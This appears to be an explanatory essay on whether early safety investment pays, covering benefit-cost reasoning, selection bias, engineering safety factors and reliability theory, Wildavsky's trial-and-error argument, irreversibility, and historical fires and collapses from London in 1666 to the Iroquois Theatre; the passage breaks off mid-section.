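# Does foresight pay? Safety margins and early investment in the safety of new technologies

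## What it means for foresight to pay

Precautionary investment means spending money or time, or giving up some benefit, to guard against a harm before it occurs. Much of the safety of modern buildings and machines came instead from building codes, testing laboratories and the study of materials that followed fires, collapses and boiler explosions. Whether investing earlier would have cost less is a question for historians and engineers as much as for economists. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question, because they have to decide how much to spend on safety before they can learn from a catastrophe which precautions are needed.

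A warehouse owner who replaces old wiring knows exactly what the electrician charged. But if the new wiring prevents a fire, nobody will learn when that fire would have started or how much it would have destroyed. Nor can anyone tell this warehouse from another that also got new wiring but would not have burned with its old wiring.

In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit the person who gave it gets afterwards. The captain of the Titanic took the blame for hitting the iceberg, but would probably have received little thanks for avoiding it. Tabarrok's other example is the ozone layer. In the 1980s people warned that ozone loss would cause skin cancers, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. A critic of Tabarrok's later cited the warnings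 as exaggerated because the predicted disaster never came. The critic overlooked the treaty, which is an easy mistake to make because a successful precaution and a false alarm both end without a disaster.

### The terms

Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. If a warehouse with old wiring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in any year, and a fire would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, or about $10,000 over ten years. A precaution can reduce the probability of a fire, as new wiring does, or limit the damage if one starts, as a fire wall does. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, covers limiting damage, since people often cannot prevent a hazard's effects altogether.

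The benefit-cost ratio is the estimated loss a measure avoids divided by its cost. If rewiring removes the $10,000 of expected loss and costs $5,000, the ratio is 2. If it costs $20,000, the ratio is 0.5, and by this criterion the owner should not rewire.

A building code is a set of legally binding minimum rules for the design and construction of buildings. One such rule is that the lowest floor of a new house near a river must stand a foot above the official flood level. A model code is written by a private or expert body and has no legal force until a government adopts it. Fine Homebuilding (2012) makes this point about the model codes of the International Code Council, an American nonprofit organisation, which include the one-foot rule. In many countries a ministry sets the national code. The United States has no single national code for ordinary buildings, according to the Congressional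 Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025); states and towns adopt a model code whole or in part, write their own, or in some places have none. Somebody then has to inspect the work, and UNDRR's *Building code* (2017) lists systematic enforcement as a critical requirement.

A retrofit is protection that an owner adds to something already built. UNDRR's *Retrofitting* gives the example of adding steel ties between the walls and the roof. Retrofits matter to the cost of delay because some codes cover new construction but not existing buildings.

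### Four questions in one

"Does it pay?" runs together at least four questions, and the same precaution can earn a yes to one and a no to another.

Whether foresight pays also depends on whose money is counted. The warehouse owner pays for the wiring, but a fire would also hurt the tenants who store goods there, the neighbours and the insurer. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. When the National Institute of Building Sciences, a body of building experts chartered by Congress, estimated the value of stronger construction, the trade magazine ENR highlighted that tenants, not developers, gained most. Building above the code can therefore lose money for the company that puts up the building even when it is a good investment for the city. Conversely, a flood wall that pushes water onto the next plot may save its owner a lot of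 money while society gains nothing.

Whether an investment in safety looks worthwhile also depends on when it is judged. Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening its brewery in Van Nuys, California, just before the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and saved $2 billion, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020). That is about $180 for every dollar spent. But the company could not have known that the earthquake was coming. If its engineers had put the chance of such an earthquake during the brewery's remaining life at one in twenty, the expected saving would have been $100 million, or nine times the cost. That would still have been an excellent investment, and just as sensible if no earthquake had come, even though it would then have saved nothing.

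Judging a decision beforehand is fairer, but it requires a probability, which often nobody has. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) distinguishes risk, where the decision-maker knows the odds, as at a roulette table, from uncertainty, where the odds are unknown or too vague to use. Engineers may know the failure rate of a familiar component fairly well, but they can't put a meaningful number on a kind of failure nobody has foreseen, or on how people will behave around a new design. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later.

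Hansson gives a thought experiment in which a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the chance of its own error. This is persuasive for the first set of lifeboats, but it is less clear where the argument stops, since doubts about the calculation would also be a reason to fit a second set, and a third.

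The value of a precaution also depends on the alternative. Most estimates compare it with doing nothing, but people seldom do nothing forever. The Congressional Research Service notes that after a collapse or a fire, officials often review whether their building code is adequate. A more realistic comparison is therefore with waiting for the first failure and acting on what people learn from it. For example, a town might be able to protect its warehouses against every known cause of fire for $12 million. If it would otherwise never act and suffer three fires at $10 million each, the precaution saves $18 million. But if the first fire would reveal the one fault that mattered, and the town could then correct it everywhere for $3 million, waiting would cost $13 million in all and the precaution would save only $1 million. Acting early would again be much better if the first fire killed hundreds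 of people, or if correcting the fault meant tearing open every wall in town.

American regulators face a milder version of this. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites federal guidance that an agency will overstate both the benefits and the costs of a new rule if it assumes technology would otherwise stand still when change is likely. The choice of comparison also matters for building codes. The National Institute of Building Sciences compares hurricane rules in the 2018 model codes with those of about 1990, and reports that code-writers strengthened the rules in between with lessons from later hurricanes. A family that builds to the 2018 code is showing foresight about the next storm, but part of the knowledge in that code came from damage in earlier storms.

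The last ambiguity is whether a ratio describes the average dollar spent or the next one. Suppose that raising a house costs $2,000 a foot, and that the first foot avoids $12,000 of expected flood damage, the second $4,500, the third $2,500 and the fourth $1,000. All four feet together cost $8,000 and avoid $20,000, a ratio of 2.5, but the owner would do better to stop at three, because the fourth foot costs twice what it saves. Stopping after one foot would give the highest ratio, 6, but would forgo $3,000 of further net savings. So a high average ratio is no reason to spend more, and the measure with the highest ratio need not be the best one. In its work on building above the code, the Institute therefore looks for the "incrementally efficient maximum", the strictest level at which the added benefit still covers the added cost. Hansson's *Safety Factors* gives the example of a tree with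 a thick, strong trunk, which is better placed to survive storms but may lose the competition for light to slender trees that put their growth into height.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that came to notice because of how they turned out. It is a serious problem here because disasters lead to inquiries, court records and newspaper stories, while a precaution that worked leaves little record beyond its cost.

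In a city with 1,000 warehouses that have the old wiring, about ten would burn down over ten years, at a loss of $1 million each. Nobody would know in advance which ten, so the city would have to rewire all 1,000, spending $20 million to avoid $10 million in losses. The benefit-to-cost ratio is one half. A historian who read the reports on the ten fires would instead find a ratio of 50, because investigators would correctly conclude after each fire that $20,000 of new wiring would have saved $1 million. The reports would leave out the 990 warehouses with the same wiring that didn't burn.

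The same gap can hide a good precaution. If rewiring cost only $2,000, a neighbouring city that did it everywhere would have spent $2 million to avoid $10 million in losses, and there would be no fires to record. A record of disasters can therefore make precautions look either better or worse than they are, and adding more disasters to it does not help.

Hindsight makes the problem worse because, as the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman observes, experts, officials and journalists look for precursors after every serious accident. They usually find some, since odd noises and ignored memos also precede many days when nothing goes wrong. Airlines, chemical plants and some hospital departments have tried to record near misses as well as accidents. This is a partial remedy, because it adds some of the uneventful cases to the record, but only those that someone noticed and chose to report.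 *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (Van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) counts both accidents and near misses as incidents, and defines a near miss as a situation in which an accident could have happened.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

No single method gets round all of this, which is why the evidence on foresight comes in so many kinds.

We can use theory to work out what would have to be true for a precaution to pay, and how much protection would then be worth buying. Engineers' safety factors, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load they expect it to bear, are partly a matter of theory. Theory can't supply the actual probabilities and costs, so a formula that uses a guessed probability still gives only a guess.

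Case histories are useful for explaining how accidents happen. A careful account of a fire can show where it started, why it spread and which missing door would have stopped it, and sometimes whether anyone had proposed the door and what it would have cost. But even a large collection of these accounts can't show how likely a fire was, because it leaves out the buildings that didn't burn.

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which beam gets the protective coating, so there is little doubt about what made the difference. It is less certain that the result will hold outside, where the coating may have been chipped for ten years and the fire may not resemble the one in the furnace. Laboratory tests are also a weak guide to rare extremes. Hansson points out that test data on a material are often too few to distinguish between two standard statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal.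 The curves agree closely for typical specimens but can differ enormously in the tails, which matter most for safety because a beam is most likely to break when it is unusually weak and the load is unusually heavy.

Accident records can supply the missing denominator, provided that somebody counted all the boilers in service and not only those that exploded. Researchers can then track the failure rate over decades and see whether it fell after a law or an inspection scheme began, though it may have fallen for other reasons, such as better steel. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, and Hauer's *Bias-by-selection* explains why for safety measures in general. Authorities tend to treat the places with the worst recent records. Some of those places were merely unlucky, and their records will on average improve even if the measure does nothing. A junction that normally has two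 crashes a year, and gets new signals after a year with five, will probably go back to about two even if the signals are useless. Hauer offered a method for estimating this bias and removing it.

Comparing protected buildings with unprotected ones in the same storm avoids much of this problem, but only if the owners did not choose the protection themselves. The Institute describes a man in Mexico Beach, Florida, who built his house to a stricter standard than the code required. It survived Hurricane Michael, and his neighbours' houses did not. The stricter standard may fully explain the difference, but someone who pays for a stronger house than the law requires may also choose a better builder and look after the roof. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying building codes, because the year a house was built or the side of a county line it stands on determines which rules apply, however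 careful its owner is. This is a natural experiment, a comparison in which a rule or event, not the researcher, determined who was protected. It can isolate the effect of the code fairly well, though newer houses differ from older ones in other ways too. The method works only after a disaster has struck, and it measures only the damage avoided, so the cost of compliance has to come from another source.

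Benefit-cost models are the only method that compares costs and benefits for disasters that have not happened yet. The modeller combines the chance of each hazard with the damage it would do to each type of building, with and without the measure, and adds up the difference over the building's life. Every step rests on an assumption, and some assumptions are as much ethical as technical. One is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future benefits. The Institute itself asks whether the 7 percent rate used in federal practice makes economic and ethical sense. A loss of $1 million fifty years from now counts as about $34,000 today at 7 percent, and about $228,000 at 3 percent. A $100,000 precaution that would prevent this loss is therefore worth buying at 3 percent but not at 7 percent, even if everyone agrees about the engineering.

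Researchers who study who pays for protection look at whether households buy it when they can, whether voters reward governments that provide it, and whether insurers charge less for safer buildings. Their results are evidence about whether anyone will make a worthwhile investment. They are much weaker evidence about whether an investment is worthwhile, because people may turn down a good precaution if they lack money or information, or if someone else would get the benefit.

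## How safety margins work and how much margin is worth buying

The most common precaution in engineering is extra strength. Builders have added it since antiquity, but engineers began to quantify it only in the nineteenth century. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to a manual of applied mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858. According to *Safety Factors*, the earliest known use of explicit factors in design dates from the 1860s, when the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

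A part with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the load its designer expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives 2 or 3 as common values for bridges and similar structures. One structure may have several safety factors, since a beam that can take a heavy load without bending out of shape may still crack after a million light ones. Engineers sometimes state a safety margin as a difference instead of a ratio, as with the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

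Engineers set safety factors mostly from experience. The structural engineer T. V. Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, wrote in 1972 that the factors had evolved from the record of which structures stood and which failed, with some help from research. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, liken this to a blindfolded walker looking for the highest point in a hilly landscape, who feels which way the ground rises, takes a step and forgets the path behind. The walker may get quite high without being able to explain how. The safety factor is therefore an odd example of foresight, because it protects a new building against future failures but its value comes partly from past failures of other buildings.

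Safety margins also seem odd given how precisely engineers calculate. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) remarks that they calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%.

### What the spare strength is for

Structural mechanics textbooks give five reasons for a safety margin. The load may be heavier than the designer foresaw. The material may be weaker. The theory of how the structure fails may be inaccurate, or the structure may fail in a way nobody knows about. And somebody may make a mistake in the design or the arithmetic.

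Hansson classes heavy loads and weak materials as variability. An engineer can weigh the contents of 500 library floors, or pull 500 steel bars until they break, and plot how often each value occurs. He classes inaccurate theories, unknown mechanisms and human error as genuine uncertainty. Such tests can't measure how often engineers overlook a way for a building to fall down. A single safety factor covers all five, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell whether a given factor is too large or too small.

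### From a factor to a probability

During the Second World War, aircraft designers came to treat loads and material strengths statistically, as random quantities. Soon afterwards, the British and American professional bodies for civil engineers each set up a committee to find a more rational approach to safety. Each committee included at least one member with a background in aircraft design, and they reported in 1955 and 1956. According to Galambos, many engineers considered the American committee's paper by A. M. Freudenthal the definitive work on the subject.

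The method starts with two curves, one for the load and one for the strength. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength, which can happen wherever the curves overlap. To find the probability, the engineer takes one possible load, multiplies the chance of that load by the chance that the strength is lower, and adds up the products for all possible loads. If the two quantities are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the whole sum depends on one number, the reliability index:

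β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how widely values spread around their mean. So β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure.

Suppose that the load on a building has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the standard deviation of its strength is 10% of the mean strength. The safety factor here is the ratio of mean strength to mean load. With a factor of 1.5, strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. The margin, which is strength minus load, then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25, so β is 50/25 = 2. If the margin is normally distributed, it falls below zero, and the building fails, with a probability of about 2.3%.

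| Safety factor | Mean strength | Standard deviation of strength | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 15 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 200 | 20 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| 2.5 | 250 | 25 | 4.7 | 0.00014% |

Each increase of 0.5 in the safety factor makes failure more than a hundred times less likely. But buildings with the same safety factor can have very different probabilities of failure. If the material's strength varied twice as much as in the table, a building with a safety factor of 2 would have a β of 2.2 and a 1.3% probability of failure, about sixty times as high as in the table. If the load and the strength both varied half as much as in the table, a building with a safety factor of 1.5 would have a 0.003% probability of failure, which is lower than the table's figure for a safety factor of 2.

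In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), Freudenthal argued that the safety factor is a distribution, because strength and load both vary, and that any single value indicates only roughly where the distribution lies. He thought engineers should replace it with the probability of failure, which he considered the only rational measure of safety. He also thought that this probability has to refer to a period of use, and that designing a structure to last forever is as unrealistic as designing it never to fail. A bridge with a one-in-10,000 chance of collapsing each year has about a 0.1% chance of collapsing within ten years and about a 1% chance within a hundred. *Reliability Bases of Structural Safety and Design* (1974) likewise argues that under uncertainty engineers can assure safety only as a probability of survival.

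### Partial factors and target reliabilities

Galambos agreed that engineers were wasting good data, but he thought they still needed judgment. He called the traditional safety factor and fully probabilistic design "idealized extremes", because the first implies that statistics can capture nothing and the second that they can capture everything. Tests can show how much the strength of steel varies, but they are much less useful for assessing imperfect construction work or the simplifications in the theory.

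His compromise was load factor design. The designer multiplies each load by its own factor, multiplies the nominal strength by a strength factor, and checks that the factored loads together do not exceed the factored strength. The designer's daily work hardly changes, but the people who write the standard use probability theory to help choose the factors. They can set a low factor for the weight of the building itself, which is fairly predictable, and a higher one for wind. They can also require more strength in a member whose loss would bring down the whole structure than in one whose loss would do only local damage. Galambos said American practice then ignored this distinction.

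The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, now work in much this way, using partial factors. Designers multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads, such as snow, wind and people, by 1.5. They also divide the strength of each material by a factor specific to that material. The starting strength is already cautious, usually a value that 95% of specimens exceed.

Suppose a member carries a permanent load of 40 and a variable load of 60. The load factors raise the total from 100 to 144. If the member is a concrete column, the material factor is 1.5, so its cautious strength must be 216. The cautious strength of concrete is about 84% of the mean, according to the values in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023), so the mean strength must be about 256. If the member is a steel beam, the material factor is 1.0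 and the mean strength only needs to be about 173. The difference is reasonable because steel varies less than concrete, and engineers can predict how a steel beam bends more accurately than how a concrete column crushes.

The Eurocodes aim for a β of 3.8 over fifty years, or a failure probability of about one in 14,000. Köhler and colleagues calculated what the factors achieve across 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. The standard lets each country choose among three ways of combining loads. The simplest gives an average β of 3.74, close to the target, while the other two give 3.51 and 3.48. But individual cases under the simplest method range from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about one failure in 120 to one in 300,000. Two structures that both meet the code may therefore have calculated risks that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

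Much of this spread comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for all variable loads. Köhler and colleagues gave each type of load its own factor: 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow, 1.60 for people and furniture, and only 1.19 for permanent loads. The standard deviation of β then fell from 0.46 to 0.24, while average safety stayed about the same. They think the present spread wastes material.

Countries have used all three methods for about twenty years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. This is reassuring about the general level of safety, but it can hardly show which method is best, because the gap between the highest and lowest averages is one or two extra failures among 10,000 members over fifty years. Nobody would notice that without very good records.

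### When the next step stops paying

To justify a target of 3.8 rather than 3 or 5, society has to consider costs. In *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956), Freudenthal proposed deriving safety factors from the variation in loads and strengths, and he already included economic considerations.

Suppose the building in the table costs 100 with a safety factor of 1.5, each further step of 0.5 adds 2, and a failure costs 1,000. If the building costs $10 million, a failure costs $100 million, which would cover rebuilding and nine deaths at about $10 million each. That is roughly the value of a statistical life in the United States, the figure the government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death.

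With a factor of 1.5, the expected loss is 2.3% of 1,000, or about 23. Raising the factor to 2.0 costs 2 and reduces the expected loss to 0.2, so the owner gets back about eleven times the money. Raising it again to 2.5 also costs 2 but removes only the remaining 0.2, so nine-tenths of the money is wasted. This second increase would break even only if a failure cost about 10,000, which in this example means a collapse that kills about a hundred people.

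As with the raised house, the owner should stop when the next bit of protection costs more than it saves. The economist Charles Jones has used a similar balance to model how much to spend on reducing AI risk. If each small addition of strength costs the same, the best factor is about 1.93 when a failure costs 1,000, about 2.16 when it costs 10,000, and about 2.39 when it costs 100,000. The best factor rises surprisingly little because the bell curve has such thin tails that a small amount of extra strength offsets a tenfold increase in the cost of failure.

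Too little margin also costs far more than too much. An owner who builds to 2.5 when 2.0 would do loses 1.8, while one who builds to 1.5 when 2.0 would have been better loses about 20 on average. So an owner who isn't sure which factor is right should choose the higher one, and doesn't need precise probabilities to decide. But this depends on strength being cheap. If each step cost 30 instead of 2, even the step from 1.5 to 2.0 would cost more than it saved.

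### Errors in the calculation itself

All these results assume the normal distribution, though there is seldom enough test data to establish the shape of the tails. Lognormal curves, which have a longer upper tail, give failure probabilities of 2.9%, 0.07% and 0.0013% at factors of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, with the same means and standard deviations. The probability is close to the normal result at 1.5 but almost ten times as high at 2.5. With lognormal curves, raising the factor from 2.0 to 2.5 would break even if a failure cost about 2,900, instead of about 10,000.

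The model may also omit a way of failing altogether, which is more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Multiplying these chances gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, but only if the valves fail independently. If they are in the same factory hall, one fire may destroy all three.

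Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the model of the building omits something. The effect on the best margin depends on what the model omits.

The calculation might have left out the chance of a hole opening in the ground, which would destroy the building however strong its beams were. Including it adds about 10 to the expected loss at every safety factor, so the calculated loss of 0.2 at a factor of 2.0 was about fifty times too low. Raising the factor to 2.5 is still no more worthwhile than before, because stronger beams don't help. The owner should look for another kind of protection. Spending 2 on something that halved the damage from a collapse, such as better escape routes, would reduce the expected loss by about 5.

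Or it might be a leak that slowly corrodes the steel until the building has lost half its strength. A building with a factor of 2.0 would then have an effective factor of 1.0 and a 50% chance of failing. With an original factor of 2.5, the chance would be about 14%. With a 1% chance of such a leak, the expected loss is 5.2 at a factor of 2.0 and 1.4 at 2.5. The step from 2.0 to 2.5, which earlier wasted nine-tenths of its cost, now saves 3.8 for an outlay of 2. A further step to 3.0 would save only 1.2, so it would not be worthwhile.

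So a small chance that the model has missed something can matter more than everything it includes. The step to 2.5 is worth its cost if the chance of such a leak is above about 0.5%, and engineers don't have the data to tell a 0.3% chance of an overlooked mechanism from a 1% chance.

Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that it should not. They think probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to produce an objective probability of failure, and engineers need safety factors for the dangers they can't put meaningful probabilities on. Hansson's case for the lifeboats rested on the same doubt about whether a calculation can allow for its own error.

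A follower of Freudenthal could reply that the leak example does exactly this, since it assigns 1% to an error in the model and carries on calculating. They could add that an owner who pays for a factor of 2.5 without naming a probability is still acting as if the chance of a leak were above 0.5%, and that it would be more honest to say so. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that probabilities should in principle be able to cover every kind of uncertainty, but observes that engineers still also rely on other methods, such as quality assurance and robustness design, which aims to stop local damage from spreading. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) had already proposed a middle course, in which engineers calculate with probabilities where they have them and use a separate "uncertainty factor" for what they don't know.

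The calculation supports Freudenthal on one point, since every choice of margin implies some view of the probabilities. It supports Doorn and Hansson on another, since nobody has measured the probability that decides the leak example. It is still useful because it shows how large a doubt has to be before more margin is worth buying.

Safety factors don't guarantee protection against unknown risks either, because a rule of thumb can be too lax. Toxicologists have used them since 1954, when two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose that harmed no animals by 100 to find an acceptable dose for people. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, rats tolerate 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram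 of body weight, and dividing by the first factor of 10 gives 0.4 milligrams for humans. A statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless dose for humans anywhere between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams, so the 0.4 milligrams that the rule treats as safe could be harmful.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The calculations so far assume that the owner must decide everything in advance. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies had come to rely far too much on deciding in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation (preventing errors before they occur) with resilience (recovering from errors and learning from them). He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

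Wildavsky had set out much of the argument in a letter to *American Scientist* just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that the possible harms are endless compared with those that occur. A society that tries to guard against all of them will use up the resources it needs to respond to the one that happens. It will also learn less, because fewer trials produce fewer mistakes to learn from. The first models of a new machine are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. He thought the steam engine could never have met a demand for proof of safety in advance.

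The later book adds that safety and danger come from the same things. Blocking a new technology because of its risks also gives up whatever safety it would have brought, and nobody counts the people it would have saved. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review in *Reason* magazine, quotes Wildavsky's description of anticipation as a strategy "based on a fear of regret". He preferred to let many people take small risks separately. Some would be harmed, but everyone else would learn from them.

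According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky did favour anticipation where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Ordinary loads on a bridge meet both conditions, so even by his test a bridge should have a safety margin. An overlooked mechanism does not meet them, because nobody has predicted it. But spare strength helps against a corroded joint, a bad weld or an overloaded floor without anyone having to predict exactly what will go wrong. In this respect a safety factor resembles the general capacity to cope with surprises that Wildavsky wanted, even though the owner has to pay for it in advance.

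Wildavsky also objected to adding caution on top of a risk assessment. An assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, so adding caution counts the badness twice. This criticism is fair if the probabilities include the chance that the assessment is wrong. In the leak example they did not, and the extra margin was worth its price.

The example can also support his view. Suppose that inspectors could reliably find the corrosion before the building failed, and that a repair would cost 50. The owner could then keep the factor of 2.0 and pay for the repair in the one case in a hundred where the leak appeared, at an expected cost of 0.5. This would be cheaper than building to 2.5, as long as the inspections cost less than about 2.7. Inspection and repair can be a better investment than extra strength, provided that the damage can be detected before it causes a failure.

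Short disputes Wildavsky's inference that, because rich societies have grown safer, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. He answers that many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that government monitoring of public health, which is a form of anticipation, deserves some of the credit for the increase in safety. He also complains that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society without asking who benefits and who is harmed. People who may be injured by someone else's experiment will take little comfort from knowing that others will gain. Finally, he asks whether the natural world has tipping points beyond which it cannot recover.

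### Losses that nobody can reverse

Trial and error works only if someone can try again, as Wildavsky himself recognized. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible decisions need different treatment even when the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Suppose a town can build a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam would earn 30 in its first ten years. After that the town will know how much the valley was worth, and the dam is equally likely to bring a further gain of 100 or a loss of 120. Building now has an expected value of 30 + 50 − 60, or 20. This is better than never building,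 so the dam passes a simple benefit-cost test.

But if the town waits ten years, it gives up the 30 and then builds only if the news is good. Waiting is worth half of 100, or 50, which is more than twice as much as building now. Waiting is better only because the town can't undo the flood. If it could drain the valley again at no cost, it should build at once, because it would collect the 30 and could still reverse the decision after bad news, for an expected value of 80.

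This is an answer to Wildavsky where an error would be permanent, but it does not always favour precaution. Spending on safety is often irreversible too, since an owner can't recover the cost of extra steel in a building that turns out not to need it. An owner who waits for better information before paying for protection reasons the same way as the town that waits before building the dam. The choice should depend on which mistake is larger and harder to correct. In the building example, the unnecessary steel costs 2 and the collapse costs 1,000.

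The argument also assumes that the town will learn the value of the valley while it waits. Wildavsky argued that people often learn only by trying, in which case waiting may teach them nothing. A small trial can then be better than either waiting or going ahead on a large scale. Suppose a company plans a hundred buildings of a new design, with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw shared by all of them. If it builds them all at once, the expected loss is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000. If it builds one and watches it, the expected loss is only 1% of 1,000, or 10, provided the company can learn from the first collapse what to correct in the other ninety-nine. But if the flaw takes thirty years to appear, the company will probably have built all hundred before it learns anything.

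## Case histories of fires and building collapses

In the last example, a company could put up a hundred buildings before anyone discovered a flaw they all shared. This section compares six real cases from between 1666 and 2017 by whether anyone knew of the hazard beforehand, what prevention would have cost, what the failure cost, and how soon a rule followed. Five are disasters. In the sixth, engineers strengthened a New York skyscraper before anything went wrong.

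### The Great Fire of London, 1666

Londoners had good reason to know their city could burn before the Great Fire of 1666. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, an essay on the history of fire safety, lists earlier great fires there in 1135 and 1212. It also quotes Daniel Defoe's remark that the buildings looked "as if they had been formed to make one general Bonfire", but Defoe was a small child in 1666 and wrote this decades later, with hindsight. A 1665 letter from Charles II to the Lord Mayor is better evidence. The king warned that narrow streets and overhanging houses created a danger of fire. He authorised the city to imprison builders who broke the rules and to pull down dangerous buildings, but the city did little about it.

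The Great Fire of London started in a baker's shop in Pudding Lane on 2 September 1666 and burned for four days. It destroyed about 13,200 houses, 87 parish churches and St Paul's Cathedral, and contemporaries put the loss at around £10 million. Officials recorded only a few deaths, though the true number may be much higher.

Nobody seems to have worked out what it would have cost to make London safe. On the first morning of the fire, the Lord Mayor could have taken a cheaper precaution by pulling down the houses in its path. He hesitated, reportedly because he worried about who would compensate the owners. The fire officer Gregory Havel writes in *What Building and Fire Codes Tell Us* that sailors later blew up houses with navy gunpowder, and the fire died down when it reached the rubble. Even a hundred demolished houses would have been less than 1% of the number that burned. But most fires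 in London went out without destroying the city, and pulling down a hundred houses at every alarm would also have done a lot of damage.

Parliament passed the Rebuilding Act in February 1667, five months after the Great Fire of London. New houses had to have outside walls of brick or stone. The Act set the thickness of the walls and the number of storeys for each class of house, and the city appointed surveyors to check the work. A tax on coal helped pay for public works, such as wider streets.

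The fire also made the rule much cheaper to obey. Suppose that a timber house cost £100 to build and a brick one £130. Before the fire, an owner who wanted brick had to pull down a sound house and pay the full £130. After the fire, the owner had to rebuild anyway, so brick cost only £30 more than timber. This lower extra cost is a reason to wait, separate from any benefit of learning, although it hardly makes up for losing 13,200 houses. It also explains why rules on new construction tend to come sooner than rules on existing buildings. The Act did not apply to Southwark, across the river, where another fire destroyed about 500 houses in 1676.

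Fires do not always lead to rules, either. According to Havel, Dutch colonists in New Amsterdam, now New York, banned wooden chimneys in 1648 after several fires, but settlers elsewhere in North America kept building them into the nineteenth century. Boston burned in 1653, 1679, 1711 and 1760, and Havel cites it as a city that rebuilt each time with the same materials and methods.

### The Pemberton Mill, 1860

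The Pemberton Mill was a five-storey cotton mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts. It collapsed on 10 January 1860, less than seven years after it was finished, with hundreds of people at work inside. That evening a lantern set fire to the wreckage while rescuers were still digging. Estimates of the deaths range from about 90 to 145.

The coroner's jury blamed the cast-iron columns that held up the floors. A foundry makes a hollow column by pouring iron around a core. If the core shifts, the column comes out thick on one side and thin on the other, but looks normal from outside. In this mill, some columns had walls far thinner than designed, and the owners had filled the floors with heavy machinery.

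This makes the hazard harder to classify than London's. Ironfounders knew that cores could shift, but apparently nobody knew that it had happened here. After the collapse, newspapers reported that the walls had shown signs of weakness during construction and that the builders had braced them with iron. But reporters were looking for warning signs by then, and problems with the walls would not have shown the builders that a column was thin.

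Prevention would probably have cost very little compared with a mill, since someone could have drilled a small hole in each column and measured the thickness of the iron. This is a guess, because nobody priced such an inspection at the time, and it covers only the one check that turned out to matter. An owner in 1853 who wanted to be safe would have had to check the columns, foundations, floor beams and brickwork, without knowing which was faulty.

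Of the five disasters, this one had the weakest effect on the law. Massachusetts passed the first American factory inspection act seventeen years later, in 1877. By then another mill fire, at Fall River in 1874, had killed many workers, and the act dealt mainly with dangerous machinery and escape from fire. Insurers also drew up standards for mills. In 1880, according to Havel, the National Board of Fire Underwriters listed recommended features for new mills, based on the causes of major fire losses over the previous decades. The list was meant to prevent fires, so it is not clear that it would have helped anyone find a badly cast column.

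### The Iroquois Theatre and the Triangle factory

By 1900 engineers could design a large building that would survive a fire. Two of the deadliest American fires of the following years killed hundreds of people inside buildings that survived.

The Iroquois Theatre opened in Chicago in November 1903, and its managers advertised it as absolutely fireproof. In a magazine column, *Fire Code for Software*, Ganssle (2004) writes that fire captain Patrick Jennings inspected the theatre shortly before it opened and found no sprinklers, exit signs or fire alarms. The standpipes, which supply water to firefighters' hoses, were not connected. Officials let the theatre open anyway. Ganssle attributes this to bribery but cites no source.

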